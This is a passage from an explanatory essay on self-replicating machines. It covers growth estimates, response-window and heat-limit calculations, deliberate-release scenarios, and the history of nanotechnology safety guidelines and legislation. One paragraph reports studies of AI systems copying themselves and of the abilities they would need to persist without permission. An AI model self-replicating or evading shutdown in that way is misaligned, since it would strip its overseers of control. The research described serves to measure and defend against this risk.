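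Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published estimates for the whole economy in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The paper argues that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. It estimates that if robots then replaced the workers, the number of robots and factories could double about once a year with existing kinds of physical technology. It also suggests that very small machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, and one reason it gives is that some living things grow that fast.

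The one-year estimate assumes that AI can do all the mental work and robots all the manual work. To see what else it requires, suppose an economy has $3 of equipment and buildings for every $1 it produces in a year, and 5% of that stock wears out annually.

| Assumption | Time for the stock to double |
|---|---|
| Owners reinvest all output | 2.8 years |
| Owners reinvest half, and people consume the rest | 6.3 years |
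| Equipment produces just over three times as much, and owners reinvest everything | 1 year |

Tripling the output of existing equipment is plausible, since a workshop that operates for 40 hours a week could run for up to 168 if robots staffed it. But refineries and chip plants already work day and night, so round-the-clock robots would add little there. If chip production could double only every three years, robot production would eventually slow to the same pace, unless engineers found a way to use fewer chips in each robot. Mines, power lines and building permits could cause similar delays.

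These objections make a one-year doubling time look optimistic for the first few doublings. They don't rule out growth much faster than today's, and even with the six-year doubling time, industry would grow roughly tenfold in 20 years.

The economic route also avoids a problem that designers of small seeds have not solved, which is how to fit a chip plant into 100 tons. If robots and AI gradually took over people's jobs, the world economy as a whole could become a self-replicating machine. It would be much too large to send to the Moon, but its growth would have many of the consequences that planners worry about.

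### Cells, molecules and programs

Living cells already make their own parts, so researchers who start with cells can skip most of the closure problem. In 2021 Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues reported that small clusters of frog cells, known as xenobots, could reproduce in a way no known animal does. The clusters swam around a dish and pushed loose cells into piles, and large enough piles developed into new swimming clusters. The researchers supplied the loose cells and the dish, and the process stopped after a few generations. According to Zhang and colleagues, purely electromechanical machines have struggled to match this result.

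A xenobot gathers components much as the Columbia robot does, except that its components can grow and repair themselves. But these components need water, warmth and nutrients, and are hard to instruct to make a motor. Microbes might still do some of the work in a larger system. *More Recent Developments* describes an experiment on the International Space Station that studied whether microbes can extract valuable materials from ore in very low gravity, and a proposal to grow buildings from engineered fungi on other planets. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin suggest that combining biology and machinery could be the easiest way to make a large replicator.

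Software is far ahead of both. Worms have copied themselves between computers since the 1980s, and researchers now test whether AI systems can do the same. In December 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had produced working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The researchers had set the task and provided the computers. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the separate abilities an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running without permission. The institute concluded that the models of the time were not a credible threat, although they had many of these abilities and were improving rapidly. Today's models are considerably more capable, so those results are better treated as a minimum.

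These programs copy information. They depend on computers, electricity and networks that people provide, so they are far from production closure. They can still spread extremely fast because millions of suitable computers already exist.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasts for physical replicators have a poor record. Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, said in a 1979 speech in San Francisco that the necessary technology already existed and that development could take "a decade or so." Freitas and Merkle reproduce the speech, along with a report that it embarrassed some NASA officials.

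| Forecaster | Year | Expectation | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosch | 1979 | Self-replicating factory within about a decade | Nobody has built one |
| Farmer and Belin | 1990 | Artificial organisms that reproduce and evolve, within 50 to 100 years | The period begins in 2040 |
| Joy | 2000 | Breakthrough for molecular assemblers, probably within 20 years | It did not happen in time |
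| Taylor and Dorin | 2020 | Molecular progress soon; more work on large maker-replicators over several decades | Still open |
| Borgue and Hein | 2020 | Probe that copies 70% of its mass, feasible in the near term | Still a concept |
| Shubov | 2021 | No date, and possibly not until people have settled the solar system | Still open |

Hardly anyone paid for the work, so the missed dates don't prove that the task is as hard as it now looks. The 1980 study cost less than $1 million. One of its supporters, the robotics researcher Charles Rosen, tried to get American agencies to fund self-replicating robots and failed. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer who heard from robotics managers that the idea was too difficult, would take too long and "was not necessary anyway." Anyone who bases a forecast on the past 45 years of progress is therefore partly assuming that funding will stay low.

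Taylor and Dorin allowed for this by making their estimate for large maker-replicators depend on funding. They expected harmful software to be the most pressing danger in the near term. Among physical replicators, they thought molecular systems would make the most progress first, partly because these may cost less to develop. Large maker-replicators would come later, probably for use in space, and large evo-replicators last. Their "several decades" refers to when work on large maker-replicators is likely to become a bigger enterprise, and they didn't say when anyone would finish one.

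The order still looks sensible, although large maker-replicators may now come earlier in it. Musk has far more money than NASA's team ever had, and AI can do some of the control and design work. A partly self-replicating factory that imports its chips and precision parts could plausibly be built within two decades if someone pays for it. Full closure in a compact seed looks several decades away, but that estimate is much less certain than it was in 2020 because nobody knows how much AI will speed up the experiments.

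Several developments would justify a shorter estimate:

- A robot's offspring builds another robot, with nobody steering either of them. Zhang and colleagues are working on this. It would show that the control problem is easing, but it would say little about parts.
- A machine assembles working copies of itself from separate motors, chips, bearings and gears. This would complete the second stage of NASA's plan.
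- A machine makes a useful motor from raw metal, winds the coils and assembles it without human hands.
- AI agents design robots that stay upright and keep working in physical tests the agents haven't seen.
- A small plant makes adequate control electronics from raw materials, using equipment that the rest of the factory could reproduce.

The last of these should shorten the estimate most, because designers from NASA's team to Borgue and Hein have relied on Earth to supply microelectronics. Observers could also track what robot makers buy from other companies. They would need to check which parts are bought as well as their total weight, since a factory could make 99% of its own mass and still be unable to make any chips.

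## Whether replication could get out of control

A self-replicating factory that can't make its own chips can't grow faster than its chip supply for long. To spread against their makers' wishes, replicators would have to keep copying themselves after everyone who supplied them had decided to stop supplying them.

### What would have to be true

Replication could get out of control only if three conditions held at once. The machines would need usable material and energy outside the factory or laboratory. They would need enough closure to turn that material into complete, working copies. And they could not depend on people for anything essential, such as parts, fuel or instructions.

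If any of these conditions fails, growth stops, sometimes after a delay. Suppose 1,000 factories double in number every year, each new factory needs a crate of imported chips, and the existing ones hold 3,000 spare crates in total. If deliveries stop, the factories can still double twice, to 4,000, before the crates run out. A factory that needs copper stops copying itself when it has used all the copper within reach. Machines that need transmitted instructions stop copying themselves when the transmitter shuts down. The existing machines may keep running, so people could still have thousands of them to remove.

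Fast growth alone is a poor sign of danger. Freitas and Merkle describe a method called exponential assembly, in which tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, doubling their number each round. The arms need ready-made parts, power and control signals from outside, so an operator can stop the growth with a switch.

Molecular replicators would have to meet all three conditions in a very small space. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle quote, lists five abilities that a free-living replicator would need: to move around, keep out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry its own blueprints and a computer to read them, break down whatever chemicals it found, and build new parts from the results. A fabricator removed from a molecular factory would have only the last ability and would do nothing.

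Replicators can get out of control without malfunctioning or evolving. In Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, automatic factories go on stripping the land of minerals after a war because nobody can signal to them that it has ended. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but nothing limits the network as a whole. The machines work as designed, and the only fault is that people can no longer change their instructions.

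### The response window

If all three conditions held, people might still contain the machines by noticing them early enough. Let D be the smallest population that anyone can detect, and K the largest that responders can still contain. If the population doubles every T, then a time *t* after detection it is D × 2^(t/T). It reaches the containment limit when D × 2^(t/T) = K, so the response window is

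W = T × log₂(K/D)

If responders can contain a population a million times larger than the smallest one they can detect, they have about 20 doublings in which to act. That is 20 years if the machines double every year, and 20 hours if they double every hour.

Twenty years is long enough to pass laws, argue about them in court and build equipment to dismantle the machines. Large factories would also be easy to detect. The greater danger is that people would see the machines spreading and do nothing because the machines were useful. If a government waited 15 years, the population would be about 33,000 times as large as when first noticed, and only five doublings would remain. Planning for large machines should therefore focus on who can order a halt and what would trigger the order.

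Twenty hours is too short for governments to negotiate, let alone design a defence, so the equipment to stop fast molecular machines and the authority to use it would have to be in place beforehand. Sensors that could detect a population a thousand times smaller would add only ten doublings, or ten hours, while halving the machines' copying speed would double the total time available to respond.

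The formula assumes a constant doubling time. Crowding or shortages would slow the growth and lengthen the window. But the formula measures only how long responders have before they must be able to match the machines' growth, and doesn't include the time they need to complete their response.

### Freitas's estimate of the worst case

The fear of very short doubling times comes mainly from molecular machines. In 1986 Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days," a scenario later called grey goo. Freitas (2000) tried to quantify this danger in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Ecophagy is his word for molecular replicators consuming the living world. He then worked for Zyvex, a company that hoped to build molecular assemblers.

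Freitas focused on living matter because it could supply both carbon and energy, whereas ordinary rock contains very little usable energy. He estimated that the smallest replicator able to digest living matter would need about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. In his growth equation, each new component starts work immediately, so a population would double in 69 seconds. He put the total biomass of all living things at 5 million billion kilograms. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of one machine could use up all the carbon in that biomass in a little over two hours.

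Distance and shortages of raw materials would slow self-replicating machines down. Machines drifting on the wind from a single release would need nearly a month to cross the globe, although 10,000 evenly spaced releases would cut that to about six hours. Distance is therefore better protection against an accident than against an attack. The molecular machine parts that Freitas examined also contain far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

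The most important limit is heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules, and the Earth can radiate heat into space only so fast. If the machines worked too quickly, they would boil the water in their food. Even at the boiling point, the final doubling would take about 12 days. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only 4°C, which he considered close to the threshold for immediate detection, that doubling would take about 20 months. By his formula, the whole period in which heat limits growth would last roughly twice as long as the final doubling.

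In an intermediate case, with about 19°C of warming, the machines would reach the heat limit after converting only 0.001% of the world's biomass. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months, rather than the 20 minutes they would have taken at 69 seconds each.

The result depends heavily on the energy figure. If a more efficient process released a thousandth as much heat, the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that efficient, and that even after eons of evolution, photosynthesis uses about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon it captures. His estimate is therefore reasonable for early machines, but it is not a fundamental physical limit.

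Very slow replicators might not produce noticeable heat. But plants grow back, and Freitas calculated that the machines might have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass every year to outpace the regrowth. He also considered machines that first multiply somewhere else.

| Where they grow | What they use | Freitas's estimate of their growth | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed | Methane and dissolved carbon dioxide | About 20,000 tonnes when detectable | Bottom water 1°C warmer |
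| Air | Carbon dioxide and sunlight | Could block the sun within two days, ignoring the time needed to spread | Sunlight 1% dimmer |
| Rock | Minerals and sunlight | At least 2.6 years to match the mass of living things | Unfamiliar particles in soil samples |

The airborne case gives the shortest warning. The machines would double in number about every 32 minutes, so they would go from blocking 1% of sunlight to blocking all of it in about 3.5 hours. Freitas thought sensitive dust monitors might detect them at a hundred-millionth of their final population. That would extend the warning to only about 14 hours, according to the response-window formula.

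Freitas proposed a defence that uses a fine net carried by robots that don't replicate. Aircraft or rockets would release 88 kilograms of these robots over each of a million sites, and one sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours. The sky could therefore go dark before the first sweep ended. The defence could still succeed, because the machines run on sunlight and would shade one another. Their growth would stop being exponential, and they would need another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon in the air. Freitas also thought a different arrangement of nets could filter the air much faster.

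He recommended constant infrared monitoring by satellite, sampling of land, sea and air, and a long research programme on defences. He concluded that "vigilant monitoring" would allow early detection in every case he examined. His argument is stronger on detection than on defence, because detection relies on basic physics and, in several cases, on instruments that existed in 2000. The defences require molecular robots about as advanced as the ones they are fighting. If an attacker got the technology first, defenders could detect the planet warming but be unable to stop it.

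Freitas reasons that defenders can hold a population of replicators steady if they destroy machines as fast as the machines copy themselves. If destroying a machine takes 10 seconds and copying one takes 1,000, a tonne of defending robots can hold back 100 tonnes of replicators. Doubling the defence to two tonnes raises that limit to 200 tonnes, but it gives defenders less than 12 more minutes to respond, because the replicators double in that time.

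### Whether safe machines could evolve into dangerous ones

Freitas thought machines like these were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because designing one would take long and deliberate effort. They might also arise through evolution. Taylor and Dorin's comparison with invasive species assumes machines that can already evolve.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary factories could begin to evolve. The NASA team suspected that machines operating outdoors would have to reprogram themselves. *The Next Evolution* gives two reasons to agree: designers can't foresee every situation a machine will encounter there, and roboticists have found it easier to let machines learn. Freitas and Merkle's "inherently safe" replicators, by contrast, would never evolve. The two positions are compatible if the machines that never evolve stay in controlled surroundings, but it would be difficult to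 build a machine that can operate on its own in a desert and also stay the same for a thousand generations.

Drexler gives a reason to think that most machines could not evolve even if their builders were careless. In a summary reproduced in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, he says that anything that evolves must keep working and stay competitive through many small, uncoordinated changes. Living things can do this because their ancestors did. Engineers design machines by changing many parts together, and a random change to one part usually breaks the machine.

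Two of Futurismic's readers objected. One pointed out that some programs still run after losing random pieces of their code, and that computers keep working with damaged disks. The other complained that people count an organism as working if it merely survives and reproduces, but a machine as broken if it is less than perfect. The second criticism is fair, since natural selection can still act on badly damaged factories if they make copies.

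*Organic vs machine evolution*, a comment from the Foresight Institute, a think tank that promotes nanotechnology, argues that evolution acts on a machine's instructions, which may be more flexible than its body. Suppose a factory needs wider pipes. If its instructions list every pipe, valve and support separately, perhaps ten entries have to change at once. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of changing correctly during copying, the chance that all ten do is one in 10³⁰. But if the instructions contain a single number for pipe width, and the factory calculates everything else from it, the chance is one in 1,000. Engineers like such compact instructions because they make redesign easy, but they could make evolution easier for the same reason.

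Machines might also inherit faults that aren't in their instructions. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who imagines a robot arm with a construction error that makes it build other arms with the same error. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA. Someone would have to measure the finished arms to catch such a fault, because checking the blueprint before every copy or transmitting it from outside would not reveal it.

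*The Next Evolution* suggests that machines might also inherit learning, with a parent copying everything its control system had learned into its offspring. The machines' behaviour could then change over generations while their gears and motors stayed identical.

Drexler's argument is strongest against the idea that a factory machine could gradually acquire the abilities it needs to live in the wild. It would have to gain several, and most would be useless until the others were in place. The argument offers much less reassurance about the loss of a safeguard, because machines break easily and a single breakage is enough. If operators send a stop signal to a million machines and one has a broken receiver, that machine keeps copying itself while the others stop. If the fault is heritable, its descendants won't respond to the signal either.

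A rare fault is more likely to appear in a larger population of machines. Among a million lunar factories, a fault that occurs once in a trillion copies would probably never appear. A single kilogram of Freitas's smallest replicators would contain nearly 600 million billion machines, and about 590,000 of them would have the fault. Engineers can reasonably ignore some very rare faults in large machines, but they would have to design molecular machines so that even those faults were harmless.

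### Whether anyone needs free-living replicators

By 2004 Drexler had changed his emphasis. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Phoenix argued for nanofactories without free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) added that such systems would be simpler and more efficient, and complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious issues.

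The argument is that a company that wanted to make cheap goods would have no reason to pay for the equipment a replicator needs to survive on its own. A free-living replicator has to carry blueprints, a protective shell and the means to find and digest its food. In a factory, the fabricators can stay fixed in place while people supply purified chemicals and a central computer controls them. One factory can still make the equipment for another, so production could grow exponentially without any machine being able to survive outside.

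The economic argument that replicators would depend on people is convincing for factories on Earth, where chemicals and electricity are easy to buy. It is less convincing in space, because a lunar replicator is attractive mainly for its ability to run on local rock and sunlight. Ellery and Musk want replicators that don't need the supplies Phoenix and Drexler would keep. A large lunar machine would at least multiply slowly and far from anything alive, but economics would no longer guarantee that it depended on people.

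Researchers who study evolution may want replicators to have abilities that manufacturers don't want. Freitas mentions experiments to create general-purpose artificial life as one way that dangerous replicators could emerge. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's claim that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of accidental grey goo may be right about factories, but it doesn't cover that kind of research.

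Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that replication is the wrong thing to worry about. It compares two imaginary molecular factories. The first makes tiny building blocks from acetylene and assembles them into products. The second only assembles ready-made blocks. The second has perhaps a tenth of the first one's functions, but it could copy itself fairly easily because it would consist entirely of blocks. The first would need perhaps 100 times as much machinery to copy itself.

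A hostile government would learn far more from stealing the first machine, even though only the second can replicate. The example shows that a machine can be dangerous without replicating, and that a replicator can be harmless if it needs a rare input. But the Foresight Institute post goes too far in concluding that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a way of judging the risk of accidents or abuse. If someone redesigned the second machine to make its blocks from soil, its ability to copy itself would matter a great deal. Regulators should therefore consider both whether a machine can replicate and what it needs from people.

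### Deliberate release

Manufacturers who want to make goods efficiently have a reason to avoid free-living replicators, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who wants to cause harm. Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, accept that wise engineers could easily avoid grey goo, but still include it among the ways a civilization might destroy itself because someone could turn replicators into weapons.

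The difficulty of designing a replicator may not protect people for long, as Joy's argument about the spread of knowledge suggests. Freitas and Merkle recount a journalist's visit in 2004 to an Austrian programmer who had put a virus generator online. Users could name the virus and choose whether it would erase the victim's disk. The program then produced a working file, with a warning that spreading it was illegal. Skilled virus writers often publish their code without spreading the virus themselves, and people who barely understand the code then spread it. If someone ever designed a free-living replicator that worked, others could use the design without having to solve the hard problems again.

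An attacker might not need a machine that can consume everything. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk could come from simple replicators that consume one uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. Roads would supply the material, and traffic would spread the machines. The world's road asphalt has less than 1% of the mass of living things, so the disaster would be smaller, but the machine would be easier to build.

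Attackers could also shorten the time defenders have to respond. If they hid the machines until the population was 1,000 times the smallest that defenders could normally detect, the defenders would lose the time it takes for ten doublings. Freitas describes a two-stage attack in which the machines multiply quietly, then stop copying and start destroying. In the first stage, defenders have several advantages. They can stockpile robots beforehand, their robots don't have to spend effort on copying, and it is usually easier to break a machine than to build one. Once the destruction starts, only the stockpile remains a full advantage.

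Catching such an attack early would require surveillance on an enormous scale. Freitas calculated that inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ monitoring robots. Together they would fit into about 1,000 cubic metres and use only 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large power stations. But whoever controlled the network would have machines inside every person on Earth, which many people might consider a greater danger than the attack.

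### How far living replicators are a guide

Freitas and Merkle point out that people already depend on replicators. Farmers raise crops and livestock, brewers use yeast, and drug companies have used engineered bacteria to make human insulin since 1982. Charities give poor families animals that will reproduce. In their view, people have managed the risks of living replicators for thousands of years, and there is "every reason to expect this success to continue."

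Bacteria show that fast copying doesn't have to end in disaster. The fastest kinds double in 15 to 20 minutes. If a bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram kept doubling at that rate, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. This never happens because bacteria run out of food, poison their surroundings or get eaten. Freitas adds that they can digest only certain materials and need the right temperature and acidity.

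Some of these limits would apply to machines, but others might not. Living things share the same basic chemistry, so almost any organism that spreads becomes food for something else. An invasive plant may escape the insects that ate it at home, but fungi can still rot it and new enemies can adapt to it. A machine made of diamond-like material might have no predators or diseases, and its remains might not decay. However, an invasive plant arrives already able to feed and reproduce, while engineers would have to build these abilities into a machine. The comparison with invasive species is therefore more useful for judging what could happen after a free-living replicator got loose than for judging how likely anyone is to make one.

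The record with living replicators is also worse than Freitas and Merkle suggest. Epidemics have killed many millions of people, bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics, and some introduced species have proved impossible to remove. Humanity had time to recover from these failures because none of them consumed the whole living world.

Domesticated animals are a better comparison for factory machines, though the machines are generally less able to go wild. Pigs and goats can do so because their ancestors lived in the wild and they have kept most of the necessary abilities. A factory that has always relied on imported chips has no such abilities. A machine first designed to live off desert sand, and later modified to need a special ingredient, would be more like the pig. Inspectors would need to know a machine's design history as well as its current needs, because restoring an ability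 that engineers had removed could be much easier than inventing one.

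## What early planning for molecular replicators achieved

Between 1986 and about 2006, a small group worried about molecular replicators wrote safety rules for these self-replicating machines before anyone could build them. The U.S. Congress also ordered a study that was supposed to cover them. Nobody has built the machines, so nobody knows whether the rules would have worked, but we can see how far the planners got and who took them seriously.

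### From Drexler's warning to the Foresight Guidelines

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the source of the grey goo scenario, also discussed how to prevent it. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he wrote that dangerous replicators would be hard to stop, "at least if we make no preparation." He expected attempts to suppress the technology to fail because other countries would continue developing it. He wanted engineers to do the early work in sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. They would release only assemblers with limited abilities, and later build the protective shield that Joy criticized.

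The same year, Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute. Its members discussed regulation throughout the 1990s, and in February 1999 the institute and a related research group, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a weekend workshop on the subject in Monterey, California. *Foresight Guidelines* lists twelve participants, including Drexler, Peterson, Merkle and the lawyer Glenn Reynolds. Another participant, Neil Jacobstein, then ran open workshops and revised the drafts, and Freitas helped with the drafting. Foresight announced the first public version of the guidelines in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), two months after Joy's essay.

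The Foresight Guidelines followed the example of the American rules for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. Freitas and Merkle call the resemblance crude. The most important difference was that the biologists who accepted the DNA rules had experiments they could postpone or move to a safer laboratory, while in 2000 nobody had to give up anything to agree with the Guidelines' opposition to machines that could copy themselves in the wild.

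Zyvex became the first company to endorse the Guidelines, in June 2000, but this was weak evidence of outside support because Freitas and Merkle both worked there. Zyvex's president, James Von Ehr, also proposed that funding agencies, "even military ones," should require researchers to pledge to follow the Guidelines. This would have given them some of the force of the DNA rules, which the National Institutes of Health attached to its grants, but no agency appears to have taken up the idea.

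Dyson, a more independent reader, was most interested in the proposal to encrypt a replicator's instructions to prevent hijacking, and wondered whether living cells had evolved a similar defense against viruses. He thought people could relax the Guidelines later if they proved too cautious, but this assumed that experience would accumulate. Biologists gained that experience from thousands of experiments under the DNA rules. Without any replicators, nobody could learn whether the Foresight rules were too strict or too loose.

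### The House bill

The drafters did reach Congress, where Peterson testified at a House Science Committee hearing in April 2003, as did Kurzweil, who was on Zyvex's board. The hearing's background paper noted that many experts had dismissed Joy's fears as science fiction, but that his essay had energized a debate. Kurzweil told the committee that society had already encountered non-biological replicators, software viruses, and had developed a successful "immune system" for the internet without regulation. According to Freitas and Merkle, both witnesses later advised on the bill's wording, and the Guidelines helped shape an amendment.

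The bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, called for two studies that concerned replicators. The first, due within three years, would determine whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if so, when it might be possible on a commercial scale. The second, due within six years, would assess whether safe development needed standards or guidelines, including for self-replicating machines, their release into nature, defensive technologies and encryption, which the Foresight Guidelines had recommended for replicators.

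The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, according to the National Institutes of Health's summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The American Institute of Physics' *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reports that possible effects on society dominated almost three hours of debate. In the *Congressional Record* (2003), Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat on the science committee, contrasted concerns "more in the realm of science fiction" with the "very real issues" of what tiny particles might do to health and the environment, so the attention to society did not necessarily mean that members were worried about replicators.

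In August the National Science Foundation announced a $1.3 million award to the University of South Carolina for work on nanotechnology and society. Replication was only part of the project. One group planned to compare engineered replication with natural replication and ask whether the same principles could control it. The group also planned to study past cases to separate the risks that statisticians could have quantified in advance from those they couldn't.

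### Drexler and Smalley

Meanwhile, the chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a cage-shaped form of carbon, was arguing that molecular assemblers were impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he pointed out that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to put together 12 grams of carbon. Useful production would therefore take enormous numbers of assemblers, which would have to build one another.

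Smalley thought two problems ruled this out. An assembler would have to control every atom around a reaction site, and there wasn't room for that many manipulators, or "fingers". The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atom they were carrying might stick to them.

Drexler and his colleagues replied that they had never proposed such fingers. Their tools would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes and ribosomes already direct reactions without gripping every atom involved.

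Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said it would need water and so couldn't make materials like steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would position molecules mechanically and wouldn't need water. Smalley insisted that pushing two molecules together does not make them react the way an engineer wants. He ended by saying that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children."

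Experiments supported each man on a different point. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review for Congress by an arm of the U.S. National Academies, describes how researchers used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to drive every step of a simple organic reaction. Another group placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. A tool can therefore direct some reactions, so Smalley's general claim of impossibility seems too strong. But the experiments were slow and difficult, required specially prepared surfaces, and came nowhere near producing a factory that could build another factory.

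The dispute made planning harder. Chemists who agreed with Smalley had little reason to help write safety rules for machines they thought would never exist, and most of the people who did write them already believed Drexler.

### The law and the studies

Two days after the exchange appeared, the President signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The Act ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly," the process by which molecules arrange themselves into a structure, and another of whether responsible development needed standards, guidelines or strategies. Self-replicating machines were still the first topic listed for the second study, followed by their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies. Congress had also moved the deadline forward, to June 2005. Freitas and Merkle wrongly complained that the final version called only for the self-assembly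 study.

The planners lost the feasibility study they wanted. Researchers had already demonstrated self-assembly, so Reynolds compared a study of it to asking whether integrated circuits were feasible. Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) warned that molecular manufacturing could take society by surprise if nobody investigated it. Smalley's objections may have contributed to the loss of the study. The published exchange came too late to influence the decision, but he had been making the same case since 2001.

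Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported first, in *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004). Their main concern was manufactured nanoparticles, and they asked the government to set up a research programme on their toxicity. In an annex on grey goo, they found no evidence that anyone could build molecular replicators in the foreseeable future. According to the National Research Council, the British government at first accepted the need for research without saying how it would be done, then published a list of research needs in December 2005.

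The American study went to the National Research Council, whose *Statement of Task* repeated the list in the Act, including self-replicating machines. On feasibility, its committee quickly found that manufacturers already used self-assembly to make materials and simple devices. It then chose to consider the broader question of whether factories could build complex products with molecular precision.

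The committee reasoned that self-assembly alone would not be enough, because it cannot correct errors. If each join between parts had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a product with 1,000 joins would be faultless 99.9% of the time, but one with 10 million joins would be faultless only about once in 22,000 attempts. A molecular factory would therefore need ways to prevent or correct mistakes. Drexler had published designs and calculations for such systems. The committee accepted that they drew on established science, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the factories would be. It compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

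On safety, the committee focused on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. In March 2005 it held a two-day workshop that included a session on "defensive technologies, human enhancement, and ethical issues." The session's two speakers discussed enhancement and the ethics of military research, not defences against replicators. The chapter on responsible development does not discuss self-replicating machines in its main text, and its only formal recommendation is for more research on nanomaterials.

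| Question | In the House bill? | In the final Act? | What the National Research Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is molecular manufacturing feasible? | Yes | No, only self-assembly | Considered it anyway, and found that nobody could yet predict its capabilities |
| Do self-replicating machines need standards or guidelines? | Yes | Yes | Gave no answer |
| What about releasing them into nature? | Yes | Yes | Gave no answer |
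| What about defensive technologies? | Yes | Yes | Held a workshop session, but made no recommendation |
| Who should be able to develop molecular manufacturing? | Yes | No | Gave no answer |

The committee thus considered the question Congress had dropped but neglected one that Congress had kept. It had good reasons to put nanomaterials first, since workers were already handling them and companies were selling products containing them. But it could have explained in a few pages, as the British academies did, why replicators needed no rules yet, and it could also have named the evidence that would change its mind. Congress had asked for a one-time study, so later reviews had no duty to return to the subject.

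### Whether the Guidelines were any use

At least one group of engineers used the Guidelines. In 2003 and 2004, NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts paid the defence contractor General Dynamics to design a self-replicating system made of simple, movable cells. Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* reports that the designers thought a useful version would be less complex than a Pentium 4 chip, and checked their designs against the Guidelines. Peterson was pleased that the designs complied.

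This is only slight evidence that the Guidelines worked. The system was a preliminary design, so complying required almost no sacrifice, and Freitas was one of the consultants. The same few people had helped write the Guidelines, endorse them, promote them to Congress and apply them. A better test would have been whether a company with a working replicator followed the rules when it could make more money by ignoring them.

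The Guidelines changed as interest in replicators faded. Version 4 consisted of scorecards for researchers to assess themselves. Version 6, Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), covered both existing and future nanotechnology, and the Foresight Institute presented it at a meeting organized by a Senate committee. Version 6 was still labelled a draft and seems to have been the last. The institute also worked on international technical standards. *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* calls that process "glacial", as the standards body had not ratified a definition of "nanotechnology" after three years.

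The Guidelines are still somewhat useful as a checklist. An engineer designing a replicator of any size today could follow their advice and make it depend on an artificial ingredient. Producing that advice took a weekend workshop and some years of part-time work, which was worthwhile even for a small chance of preventing a serious accident. But the Guidelines fall well short of a safeguard, because nobody has shown that these measures would survive many generations of copying, and no regulator is responsible for applying them.

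The early guidelines also left large gaps. Lewis (2009) points out that they concentrated on autonomous replicators, although molecular manufacturing might first affect people by taking away their jobs. A successful defence could also cause problems, and Lewis quotes Drexler's worry that technology for suppressing terrorism would end up "suppressing too much more." Lewis considers the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the safety of recombinant DNA, a poor guide to such problems because it set aside the broader social questions.

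### Whether replicators took attention from nanoparticles

Nanoparticles received too little attention at first. Two studies found that carbon nanotubes had different toxic effects on rodents' lungs than ordinary carbon particles did. Yet papers on the toxicity of incidental fine particles, such as soot, outnumbered papers on engineered nanomaterials by about 100 to 1. Richard Denison of the campaign group Environmental Defense told the National Research Council workshop that until recently the American government had spent $10 million or less a year on the risks, out of a nanotechnology budget of about $1 billion.

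But it is hard to blame the replicator planners for this, at least financially. The South Carolina researchers' $1.3 million comes to about $325,000 a year if spread over four years. Even if all of it had gone to replication, that would be less than 1% of the $38.5 million that federal agencies planned to spend on health, safety and environmental research in 2006. Spending on those risks also roughly quadrupled while grey goo was getting the most publicity.

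The public doesn't seem to have been preoccupied with replicators either. In a 2004 survey of 706 Americans, which Dietram Scheufele described at the workshop, people worried most about losing their privacy and least about self-replicating robots. Most people knew very little about nanotechnology, so these opinions were hardly settled, but they suggest that officials could have discussed nanoparticles without first calming a panic.

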